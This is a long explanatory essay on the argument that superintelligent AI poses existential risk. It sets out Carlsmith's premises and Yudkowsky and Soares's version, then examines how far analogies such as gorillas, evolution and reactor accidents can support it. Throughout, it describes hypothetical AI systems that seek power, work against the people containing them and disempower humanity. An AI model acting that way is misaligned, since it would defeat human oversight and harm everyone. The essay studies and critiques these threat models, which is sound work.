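# The argument that superintelligent AI threatens human survival, and how much its analogies prove

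## The argument and its main terms

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems bring about human extinction, or some other loss from which humanity could never recover. The best-known argument for taking it seriously is, roughly, that companies are trying to build machines much more capable than people, that nobody yet knows how to control what these machines will aim at, and that a machine with the wrong aim and better skills than ours at planning, science and persuasion could take control of the future. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes an important step of the argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), but he names Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart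 Russell among the pioneers of the field who have voiced significant concern.

### Four terms

A *superintelligence* is an AI system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition and much of the subject's vocabulary come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it excels in only one domain. "Intelligence" here means a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and deducing, and does not imply consciousness. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) also uses the word for this cluster of abilities.

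An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A war that killed billions would not count if civilisation recovered some centuries later, because the loss would not be permanent. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might count, even if everyone survived.

*Disempowerment* is humanity's loss of the ability to determine its own future, whether or not anyone dies. Carlsmith is concerned with disempowerment that AI systems impose after people lose control of them. He does not assume that people should keep power in all circumstances.

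*Misalignment* means that an AI system has goals, or shows goal-driven behaviour, that its designers did not intend and would not want. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, whom Thorstad quotes, apply the word to a system's goals, while Carlsmith applies it to behaviour. Carlsmith distinguishes misalignment from incompetence. If a system built to make money on the stock market loses money because it misjudged a share price, it is incompetent but not misaligned, since it was still trying to do what its designer wanted. Misaligned behaviour is competent but aims at something the designer did not want. He compares it to an employee stealing from the company, and incompetence to an employee giving a bad presentation. Misalignment comes in degrees on either usage. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea, to take Thorstad's example, would already count as misaligned.

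### How developers train a neural network

Today's general-purpose AI systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. What the function does depends on its weights, billions of numbers stored in a computer. At the start of training the weights are random and the output is useless. The computer then runs through a huge number of examples. For each one it compares the network's output with the right answer and calculates an error, a number that is large when the network gave the right answer a low probability. Calculus shows, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and the computer moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

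new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight

This method is called *gradient descent*. After billions of repetitions, the network reliably gives intelligent output. Developers can then adjust the network with other signals, for instance by strengthening whatever produces answers that human judges approve of.

Developers choose the examples, the measure of error and the signal of approval, and the training procedure finds weights that score well. Nobody writes a goal into the system at any stage. The weights are very hard to interpret. *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (AI Frontiers, 2025) compares them to DNA, arguing that a biologist would struggle to predict a person's behavior from their DNA and that engineers know even less about how a model's weights relate to its behavior.

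### A short history of the argument

Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good was hopeful about this, and opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

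The pessimistic version took shape some forty years later. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review by Clara Collier, traces the basic story to mailing lists, white papers and two group blogs, *Overcoming Bias* and *LessWrong*, mostly between 2005 and 2008. In that story, an AI system improves itself very fast, the values its makers tried to give it end up distorted beyond recognition, and extinction is the default outcome. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that machines with quite different goals would tend to acquire some of the same drives. Bostrom restated the idea in 2012 as *instrumental convergence*, the claim that most capable agents are likely to seek certain means, such as survival and resources, because they are useful for most final goals. He paired it with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with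 almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily be benevolent. His 2014 book connected these claims to what he called the control problem.

In 2019, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, illustrated the concern with an example closer to ordinary engineering. In his example, a superintelligent system is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It reads the medical literature within hours, and within weeks it has given tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to test its candidate drugs.

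Carlsmith wrote his report in 2021 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to set out the argument as explicit premises that people could dispute one at a time. He put less weight than earlier writers on very rapid self-improvement and on a single actor coming to dominate the world. He also avoided relying on the idea that an AI system maximises a mathematical utility function. Carlsmith's *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, which Thorstad cites with the date 2025, condenses the report for an Oxford University Press collection. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, presented the older, starker version of the argument to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

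### Carlsmith's six premises

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. An *advanced* system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that give real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. A *planning* system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans to reach an objective. A system is *strategically aware* if its model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. A thermostat does not plan in this sense. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, plans but is not strategically aware, because its model covers only the game. A system can meet all three conditions without being superintelligent. Carlsmith deliberately chose conditions that are easier to meet, accepting that they would include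 some systems that threaten nobody.

With the short labels that Thorstad gives them, the premises are these:

1. Possibility: by 2070, it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they meet in use, than to build ones that would do so and yet look attractive enough to deploy.
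4. Power-seeking: some deployed APS systems will meet inputs that lead them to seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, because of problems with their objectives. As a yardstick for "high-impact", Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars of damage in total.
5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
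6. Catastrophe: this disempowerment will constitute an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith uses "incentives" in a wide sense. He thinks the main reason to expect APS systems is that planning and strategic awareness are useful, but he also counts cases where nobody wants those properties for their own sake. If people will pay for tables, and the cheapest way to make a table uses flammable wood, he would say there are incentives to make flammable tables. Similarly, the cheapest way to automate some task might turn out to be training a system with a broad grasp of the world, even if the task does not strictly need that understanding.

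Power-seeking has its own premise because it separates this danger from ordinary accidents. Carlsmith uses "power" to mean, roughly, whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives. A melted reactor core does great harm, but the contamination does not try to spread or outwit the people cleaning it up. An APS system that sought power would work against the people trying to contain it. Carlsmith finds it much harder to see how a malfunction without this feature could reach an existential scale before people noticed and contained it.

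The conclusion then follows by conjunction. If all six premises hold, power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. If any one of them fails, this particular route is closed, though others may remain open, since the argument leaves out many other ways in which AI could do harm. Each premise is also conditional: the reader asks how likely it is supposing that every earlier one is true. That makes it legitimate to multiply,

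P(all six) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × … × P(6, given 1 to 5)

and a reader who gave each premise 90 per cent on that basis would end at 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. Thorstad restates the premises as unconditional claims, which suits an examination of them one by one. It no longer permits simple multiplication unless the premises are independent of each other. The date is the least essential part. Carlsmith chose 2070 so that readers would keep in mind that they or their children may live to see the matter settled.

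### The looser form, and how sure its authors are

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in fewer, larger steps. As AI Frontiers summarises their argument, developers grow AI systems much as a gardener grows a plant, without understanding what happens inside. Training acts only on outward behaviour, so the resulting inner drives will almost certainly diverge from human well-being once a system has more control over its surroundings than it had in training. The system will persistently pursue those drives and direct resources towards them. It need not hate anyone, but people would lose in a conflict with it. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think this requires full superintelligence. In the story that fills the middle of their book, an AI system about as able as a moderately gifted human genius defeats humanity, helped by its ability to copy itself, think faster than people and work without rest.

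Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) condenses the argument she had heard in many conversations into a form that lies between the two. In this version, superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed. If they are, the outcomes they aim for will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they could take control of it.

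The two main versions of the argument differ sharply in confidence. Carlsmith put his overall estimate of the risk at about 5 per cent, which he called highly unstable, and later raised it to more than 10. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish "hard calls" from "easy calls" in prediction. In their view, how and when a superintelligence would defeat humanity are hard calls, but that it would do so is an easy one. The difference in confidence arises partly because the two versions address different questions. Carlsmith's figure allows for the possibility that nobody builds the relevant systems by 2070, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book assumes, as the "if" in its title indicates, that someone builds them. The book also predicts death, while Carlsmith's argument requires only permanent disempowerment that amounts to a catastrophe.

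### The comparisons

Both versions use better-known cases to make their steps plausible. The great apes are the usual example of the link between intelligence and power. Bostrom observed in 2014 that the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and Russell named this the "Gorilla Problem". Yudkowsky and Soares use orangutans, whose forests people clear because they want the land, not out of ill will. Other writers cite conquests in which one human society defeated another with the help of better technology. AI Frontiers reports that the book also uses a comparison with the chess engine Stockfish to explain how one can foresee a defeat without foreseeing the moves that cause it.

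The argument that AI could acquire the wrong goals uses human evolution as an analogy. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* summarises the version in the book's fourth chapter: natural selection optimised people for reproduction, yet they use contraception. Arguments about selfish systems use natural selection differently. *The Selfish Machine* begins with imagined aliens and asks why a superior intelligence would want to dominate us. A natural answer is that it may well have evolved by natural selection. The corresponding worry about AI is that competition among systems will favour those that look after themselves.

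The last disputed step is that people will get only one chance. According to *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, people can observe their failures and learn from them before a certain point, but after it "failure kills the observer". The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI being artificial superintelligence) supports this step with engineering disasters. In November 1982, for example, NASA sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the engineers could no longer send a correction. The essay also cites Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded after reactors of the same design had run for years.

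| Disputed step | Comparison commonly offered | What the comparison suggests | Premises it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater intelligence brings power over humanity | Humans and gorillas; conquest of one human society by another | The more capable side decides the fate of the less capable, with or without malice | Disempowerment |
| Training produces goals that nobody intended | Human evolution and contraception | A process that selects for one result can leave behind creatures that want another | Alignment difficulty, power-seeking |
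| AI systems will become selfish | Natural selection | Competition favours whatever preserves and spreads itself | Power-seeking |
| People get only one chance | Nuclear reactors and space probes | Some errors appear only in real use, when nobody can reverse them | Alignment difficulty, disempowerment |

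## What an analogy can prove

Each of these comparisons applies something known about one case, such as the gorillas' dependence on human decisions, to a case that nobody has yet observed. Scientists have argued this way for centuries, and philosophers have tried to work out what distinguishes the analogies that succeeded from those that failed.

### The form of the argument

An argument by analogy has a *source*, the better-known case, and a *target*, the case someone wants to draw a conclusion about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), by the philosopher Paul Bartha, gives the simplest form. Its premises are that the source and target are alike in certain known respects and that the source has some further feature. Its conclusion is that the target has that feature or one like it. The premises may support the conclusion strongly, weakly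 or not at all, but they never guarantee it.

John Maynard Keynes named the parts of an analogy in 1921. The known similarities between the source and the target are the *positive analogy*, and the known differences are the *negative analogy*. If nobody yet knows whether the target has a counterpart to some feature of the source, that feature belongs to the *neutral analogy*. The conclusion of an argument by analogy always concerns a neutral feature.

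Joseph Priestley's work on electricity illustrates these terms. On 21 December 1766, according to Revolutionary Players' *Electricity in Warrington*, he found that he could take electricity from the outside of a charged metal cup but not from the inside. He knew that a hollow shell exerts no net gravitational pull on a body inside it. He therefore suggested, in *The history and present state of electricity* (1767), that electric attraction follows the same law as gravity and weakens with the square of the distance, so that doubling the distance would cut the force to a quarter.

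| | Gravity (source) | Electricity (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | A body inside a hollow shell feels no net pull | No sign of electricity inside a charged cup |
| Negative analogy | Masses only attract | Charges attract or repel |
| Feature to carry over | Force weakens with the square of the distance | Perhaps the same |

In 1843, John Stuart Mill proposed judging an analogy roughly by the share of known properties on which two things agree. If they agree in nine of ten, we should expect them to agree in the next with a probability of 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections. Nobody can say how to count properties, since one similarity can usually be split into three. The properties listed are also not a random sample, because advocates pick similarities and critics pick differences.

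Counting similarities also ignores their relevance, and some similarities weaken the argument. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but the warmer Mars was probably a better home for life because freezing temperatures hinder it.

LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, give an example from AI of an analogy that lists similarities but no differences. They argue that companies, like neural networks, pursue some measure of success under constraints. Because networks learn complex tasks better from a broad objective than from explicit rules, LaCroix and Bengio conclude that looser legal principles may steer companies better than detailed laws. They judge this argument strong, while acknowledging that they have listed no negative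 analogy. One difference that might matter is that a developer can retrain a network many times before anyone relies on it, whereas a legislature has to try out its rules on a working economy.

### Hesse, Bartha and Norton

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, argued in 1966 that the relations within each case matter as well as the resemblances between them. She required that the known similarities be causally linked, in the source, to the feature that the argument carries over, and that there be no strong reason to deny the same kind of link in the target. Her other main requirement was that nobody has shown the source's essential properties and causes to be missing from the target.

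The fluid theory of heat fails this last requirement. Heat passes from hotter places to colder ones much as a fluid would, and scientists once concluded that it was a substance whose total amount never changes. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat and work convert into each other, so heat is not conserved, and conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow. Before that discovery, the argument would have passed, because Hesse's requirement covers only *known* differences. John Norton similarly argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that a warning against weak analogies would hardly have helped a scientist of the time, to whom this one looked strong. The same weakness affects any argument about a superintelligence. Nobody has observed one, so few differences are established, and almost any comparison will pass.

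Bartha thinks Hesse's conditions are on the right track but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, from its colour to its power to melt metals. He concluded that pointed rods would probably attract lightning too, and called for an experiment. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction to points, but his argument was still good. Bartha therefore accepts other kinds of connection as well, including logical, explanatory and statistical ones. But the advocate has to state the connection in the source explicitly, because otherwise no one can tell which features it depends on. Bartha calls these features the critical factors. The argument passes if at least one critical factor is known to hold in the target and none is known to be absent.

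In *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020), Bartha describes the conclusion of a good analogical argument as a serious possibility worth investigating, but he doesn't assign it a probability.

Norton doubts that any general test of analogies will work. He thinks each good analogical inference rests on some fact true of both cases, which he calls the fact of the analogy. His best example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Galileo saw through his telescope that bright points appeared in the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, then grew and joined it. Mountain peaks on Earth catch the sun before the plains do, so he inferred that the moon has mountains. He calculated from the distance between the points and the edge that the highest mountains rose about four miles.

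Norton points out that this argument hardly depends on the Earth. Galileo could have used a head turning in a room lit by a lantern, where the light reaches the tip of the nose before the rest of it. The inference relies on the fact that straight rays of light cast the shadows in each case. Someone who knows this and has seen the bright points can infer that the Moon has mountains without thinking about the Earth, so the comparison becomes a convenient way of describing the inference.

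The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates an exception with used cars. Suppose a buyer knows that make, year, mileage, condition, colour and accident history determine what a car is worth to her. She can then infer that two cars matching on all six are worth the same, but she needs to know the value of one, the source, to work out the value of the other. Norton's own engineering example works the same way. Friction in a pipe is easy to measure and heat transfer is hard to measure, so engineers calculate heat transfer from friction, using an equation that links the two. They tested the equation and found that it holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids.

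Bartha replies that Norton often has the order backwards. Galileo already understood light and shadow, but many scientists use an analogy because they do not yet know the general fact. In the nineteenth century, George Stokes and Johnstone Stoney thought that glowing hydrogen might give off light at certain frequencies for the same sort of reason that a tuning fork produces certain notes. Nobody had independent grounds for believing that atoms behave like tuning forks; that was the conclusion of the argument. Physicists then looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. The approach eventually failed, but Bartha still thinks it was reasonable to try.

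Their disagreement is mostly about the early stage of an inquiry. Bartha accepts that when an analogy turns out to be right, researchers nearly always eventually find a fact that covers both cases. So an analogy can give people a reason to look for such a fact, and once they have it, they should argue from it.

### Priestley and Reid

Priestley's argument is strong because the connection in his source was a mathematical proof. Two narrow cones extending in opposite directions from a body anywhere inside a thin, uniform spherical shell each mark out a patch of the shell. If one patch is twice as far away as the other, it has four times the area, and so four times the mass. Under an inverse-square law, each part of that patch pulls only a quarter as hard, so the pulls of the two patches cancel. This holds for every such pair of cones, so there is no net pull on the body.

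Writing out the proof makes clear which differences matter. Charges can repel as well as attract, but equal pushes cancel just as equal pulls do, so this difference does not weaken the analogy. The cup's shape is more of a concern, because the cup is open at one end and the proof is about a closed sphere. Priestley had good reason to take the inverse-square law seriously, but he had not established it.

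Charles-Augustin Coulomb did that in 1785, when he measured the force between small charged spheres by the twist it produced in a fine wire. He found that like charges repel in inverse proportion to the square of the distance between the centres of the spheres, according to the translation in Parkland College's *Law of Electrical Force*. The historian William Whewell credits Coulomb's experiments with determining the law. Physicists could then calculate electric forces without mentioning gravity, as Norton would expect, but Bartha's account better fits the nineteen years before Coulomb's experiments.

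This success is only limited encouragement, since Priestley's inference is famous because it was right. Many physicists also found the tuning-fork theory of atoms plausible, but it was wrong.

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that it was "not unreasonable" to suppose that the other planets were home to various kinds of living creatures. His reasons were that they travel round the sun and receive its light, as the Earth does, that some have moons, and that some were known to turn on an axis. Nobody has since confirmed life on any of them, but the argument was already weak when he made it.

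Reid listed similarities between Earth and the other planets but said almost nothing about how they related to life. Sunlight matters to living things on Earth, but having a moon may or may not. Because Reid could not explain how Earth came to support life, he could not say which of its features were critical or check the other planets for them. On Hesse's view, most of his similarities lacked the required causal link. Bartha's test cannot be applied until someone states how the similarities are connected to life. On Norton's view, there was no known fact about habitable planets that covered both Earth and the others.

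Later philosophers disagreed about how bad the argument was. Mill rejected it because people knew so little about the other planets. In 1933, Susan Stebbing found it suggestive and not implausible, since Reid had claimed so little. They can both be right, because Reid's similarities may make the question worth asking but certainly don't let us estimate how likely life on Mars is.

### Four uses of a comparison

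Arguments about AI run into trouble partly because people use the same comparison for different purposes. For example, a writer may offer it as an illustration, and a reader may take it as a prediction.

An illustration helps someone understand a claim but does not support it. Carlsmith's flammable tables explain what he means by "incentives", and they would do so equally well if every real table were made of steel. Pointing out that the two cases differ in other ways is not an objection.

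A comparison can also prove that something is possible. A single real case is enough, and the proof is as strong as any proof about the world can be. Birds proved that something heavier than air could fly, but not that a machine could, let alone that most attempts to build a flying machine would succeed. Human evolution likewise proves that a process that selects for one result can produce creatures that want another. It doesn't show how often this happens, or whether training a neural network is that kind of process.

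Some comparisons are meant to supply a *reference class*, a set of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. Car insurers do this with drivers, and can set reasonable premiums without knowing why any particular driver crashes. The method gives real probabilities, but it needs many cases and a rule for choosing them that does not depend on how they turned out. A single comparison is a class of one, so the outcome's frequency is either 0 or 100 per cent, and neither is a useful estimate. There are more conquests of one society by another, but anyone who uses them as a reference class also has to include the cases in which the stronger society lost, traded or stayed at home. Even then, the estimate may change a great deal with the choice of class, because a powerful AI system could be grouped with conquerors, new technologies or new species.

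The most ambitious use of an analogy is to project a causal mechanism from the source to the target. In 1934 the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann was testing synthetic drugs, chemically similar to morphine, for their effect on muscle spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on animals and then on people showed that it was an effective painkiller. If the source and target do share the mechanism, such an argument can be nearly as strong as our knowledge of the source. For example, engineers have predicted the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because the same equations govern both.

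When two things share a mechanism, the analogy between them supports only the conclusions that depend on that mechanism. In the 1930s physicists modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. *The Material Theory of Induction* reports that the model was good at predicting when a nucleus becomes unstable enough to split, but poor at predicting the energy levels of nuclei that stay whole. Similarly, someone could accept that the example of gorillas shows how intelligence brings power, yet doubt that it is any evidence of what an AI system would do with that power.

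### A worked example

The effect of projecting a mechanism can be put into numbers. Suppose that, leaving the comparison aside, you would give some conclusion a probability of 10 per cent. Suppose also that if the mechanism at work in the source is at work in the target too, the probability is 80 per cent, and that if it is not, you are back at 10. Then

P(conclusion) = P(shared) × 0.8 + (1 − P(shared)) × 0.1

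If there is a 30 per cent chance that the mechanism is shared, the result is 0.24 + 0.07, or 31 per cent, about three times the starting probability of 10 per cent. If the chance is only 5 per cent, the result is 0.04 + 0.095, or 13.5 per cent, only slightly above the starting probability. The source is the same in both cases, and the writer may have described it just as vividly.

Further research on the source would not help much. Suppose historians or biologists showed that the mechanism is more reliable than people had thought, raising the 80 per cent to 95. With a 5 per cent chance that the target shares the mechanism, the answer would rise from 13.5 to a little over 14 per cent. Raising the chance of sharing from 5 to 30 per cent, with reliability still at 80, would add 17.5 points. The argument therefore depends mostly on showing that the target shares the mechanism. That means describing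 the mechanism without reference to the source, finding out which conditions it needs, and checking whether the target meets them. Matthew Barnett complains that many users of AI analogies neglect this task.

The figure for sharing cannot come from the comparison itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an argument by analogy usually draws on things people already know, so in the standard theory of probability it is not new evidence. Someone who had already taken everything about gorillas into account should not become more worried on hearing the comparison again. One way to give analogies a role is to let them affect the starting probability. They can show that a new hypothesis deserves enough initial credence for later evidence to bear on it. A person who had never considered that humans might lose control of their future to something more intelligent could reasonably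 change their mind on hearing about the gorillas, because they had overlooked something relevant.

Several comparisons can make a case stronger than one can, but only to the extent that one can fail without the others failing. Suppose three comparisons each have a 30 per cent chance of sharing a mechanism with the target, and any one shared mechanism is enough to raise the probability of the conclusion from 10 to 80 per cent. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one mechanism is shared is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, and the overall probability of the conclusion is about 56 per cent. If all three describe the same mechanism from the same source, the chance that it is shared remains 30 per cent, and the probability of the conclusion is 31 per cent, the same as with one comparison.

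Gorillas and orangutans hardly count as two separate pieces of evidence, because the rise of one unusually clever ape explains the position of both. Comparisons from different sources can also overlap. Gorillas and conquered societies both lost out to rivals that pursued their own aims. If advanced AI systems turned out to have no aims of their own, both comparisons would fail, and adding a third conquest would not help.

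## Surpassing human ability and gaining power over humanity

Carlsmith's disempowerment premise, like the starker argument of Yudkowsky and Soares, assumes that AI systems could end up with more power than all of humanity. This assumption combines three claims: that AI will greatly exceed human ability, that it may do so quickly, and that superior ability brings power over people. A reader can accept one and doubt the others, since a system might, for example, be more capable than every living scientist and still have no means of acting against anyone.

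### Measured progress

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, tracks their progress with a measure called the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, at 60 minutes, and that of Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, at 320 minutes. Since 2024 the horizon had doubled about every 89 days. A correction in March lowered the recent figures by up to a fifth. By May, METR had estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

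Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The best score rose about 24 points in the first 29 months and 17 in the next 13.

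The most striking results are in mathematics. A few years ago, language models could not reliably say how many trophies were on a table after one was added to two. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he believed he had proved another of the seven with Claude, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described his claim as unverified. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treated it as settled in *AI #196*, written at Thanksgiving on thezvi. He reported that Anthropic had cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer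 check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the main remaining doubt is whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the conjecture.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field for AI, because a computer can often check answers easily, which lets developers give a model almost unlimited practice. There is no comparable check on a military strategy or a negotiation. A good test score also doesn't guarantee competence at a job. An essay in Persuasion points out that a machine can pass the bar exam largely by recalling the law, but a lawyer's job isn't to answer exam questions. The trends make it likely that AI will surpass people at many demanding tasks, but they are weaker evidence that it will do so in "virtually all domains", as the definition of superintelligence requires.

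### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the idea, which these figures may suggest, that intelligence is one thing and AI is acquiring more and more of it. In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined, saying that such debates are a spectator sport, and gave his arguments in writing in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026).

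One of them, which Alexander quotes in his reply, is Pinker's objection to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to AI, and finally to omniscience. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and not others. Its knowledge of the world also limits it, and it can get that knowledge only by observation and experiment. Pinker wrote again at length in November. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical verdict on the dispute, condenses Pinker's position to the idea that intelligence is a mechanism and not an elixir.

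Alexander answers that his argument needs only ordinary comparisons of ability. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense, and developers will use the same process to make GPT-6's successors. He expects progress to level off eventually but sees no good reason to think it will do so just below human ability. He accepts that AI is "spiky", better than people at some things and worse at others, but argues that if every ability keeps improving, even the weakest will eventually pass the human level.

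He compares Pinker's argument to *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues. The parody is a mock proof that machines can never be larger than humans, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person. Its reasoning is that size has many dimensions, and an object may be large in one and small in another. A snake is long but thin, and a bubble has a large surface but contains almost nothing.

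Alexander also thinks that intelligence is less fragmented than Pinker suggests. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. He also cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' test scores. The models' skills may increase together because developers keep adding computing power and data, rather than because the models have one underlying ability, just as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both increase with age. Even so, a common cause is enough to support a forecast that the next models will be better at nearly everything, provided developers can keep adding computing power and data.

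So far, Alexander has been a better forecaster than Pinker. In 2023, Pinker doubted that chatbots would improve exponentially. At the time, they still failed to work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon. Pinker now concedes that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, IT之家's Chinese summary of his letter.

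Ordinary comparisons are therefore enough to support the claim about ability, but not the claim about speed. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* criticises Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for writing of "linearly increasing intelligence", a phrase that makes sense only if equal steps on some scale are equal amounts of intelligence. Alexander can rank GPT-6 above GPT-3 without such a scale. The claim that progress has doubled in speed does require one, because otherwise ten points gained this year may not be the same amount of intelligence as ten points gained last year.

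The analogies also don't settle whether surpassing human ability would give AI power over humanity. A cruise ship is bigger than a person but can't cross a desert, so an advantage in one respect doesn't guarantee an advantage in another. Pinker's remark about experiments also applies, because a system that thinks a thousand times faster than a biologist still has to wait for the cells to grow.

### AI that improves AI

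The claim about speed goes back to Good's idea of a machine that designs better machines. In today's version, AI systems write code, run experiments and suggest ideas for the next generation of AI, which then does the same work better. Each improvement makes the AI a better researcher but also uses up one of the easier discoveries, so the next improvement takes more work. Whether the loop accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

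Suppose the first doubling of ability takes 12 months, and each doubling lets the AI do research twice as fast. The table shows how long later doublings take if each needs more work than the last.

| Work for each further doubling | Months taken by the first four doublings | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | Speeds up |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Stays steady |
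| 3 times as much | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | Slows down |

In the first row, the doubling times never add up to more than 48 months, so the formula fits infinitely many doublings into four years. Physical limits would stop the doublings before then, but ability could rise a very long way first. In the third row, the AI still improves itself, but each doubling takes longer than the last, so self-improvement alone does not imply an explosion.

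In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad questions the hypothesis that self-improving AI will gain intelligence at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave humans far behind. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. His first reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find, so research has diminishing returns. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of transistors on computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that chips run into physical limits, and that performance has often improved slowly even while the computing power behind it grew exponentially.

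He also expects bottlenecks, since the slowest part of a process can hold back the rest. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If researchers spend half their time writing code and AI makes coding ten times faster, they get through their work only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double their speed. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has applied a similar model to coding at Anthropic, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with its assumptions. The remaining work may not always be a bottleneck, because AI may later learn to do it as well.

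The *Persuasion* essay objects more broadly that virtually all real processes reach an equilibrium and stop improving. This is surely true in the long run, but the equilibrium for AI might be far above human ability, in which case it would offer little reassurance.

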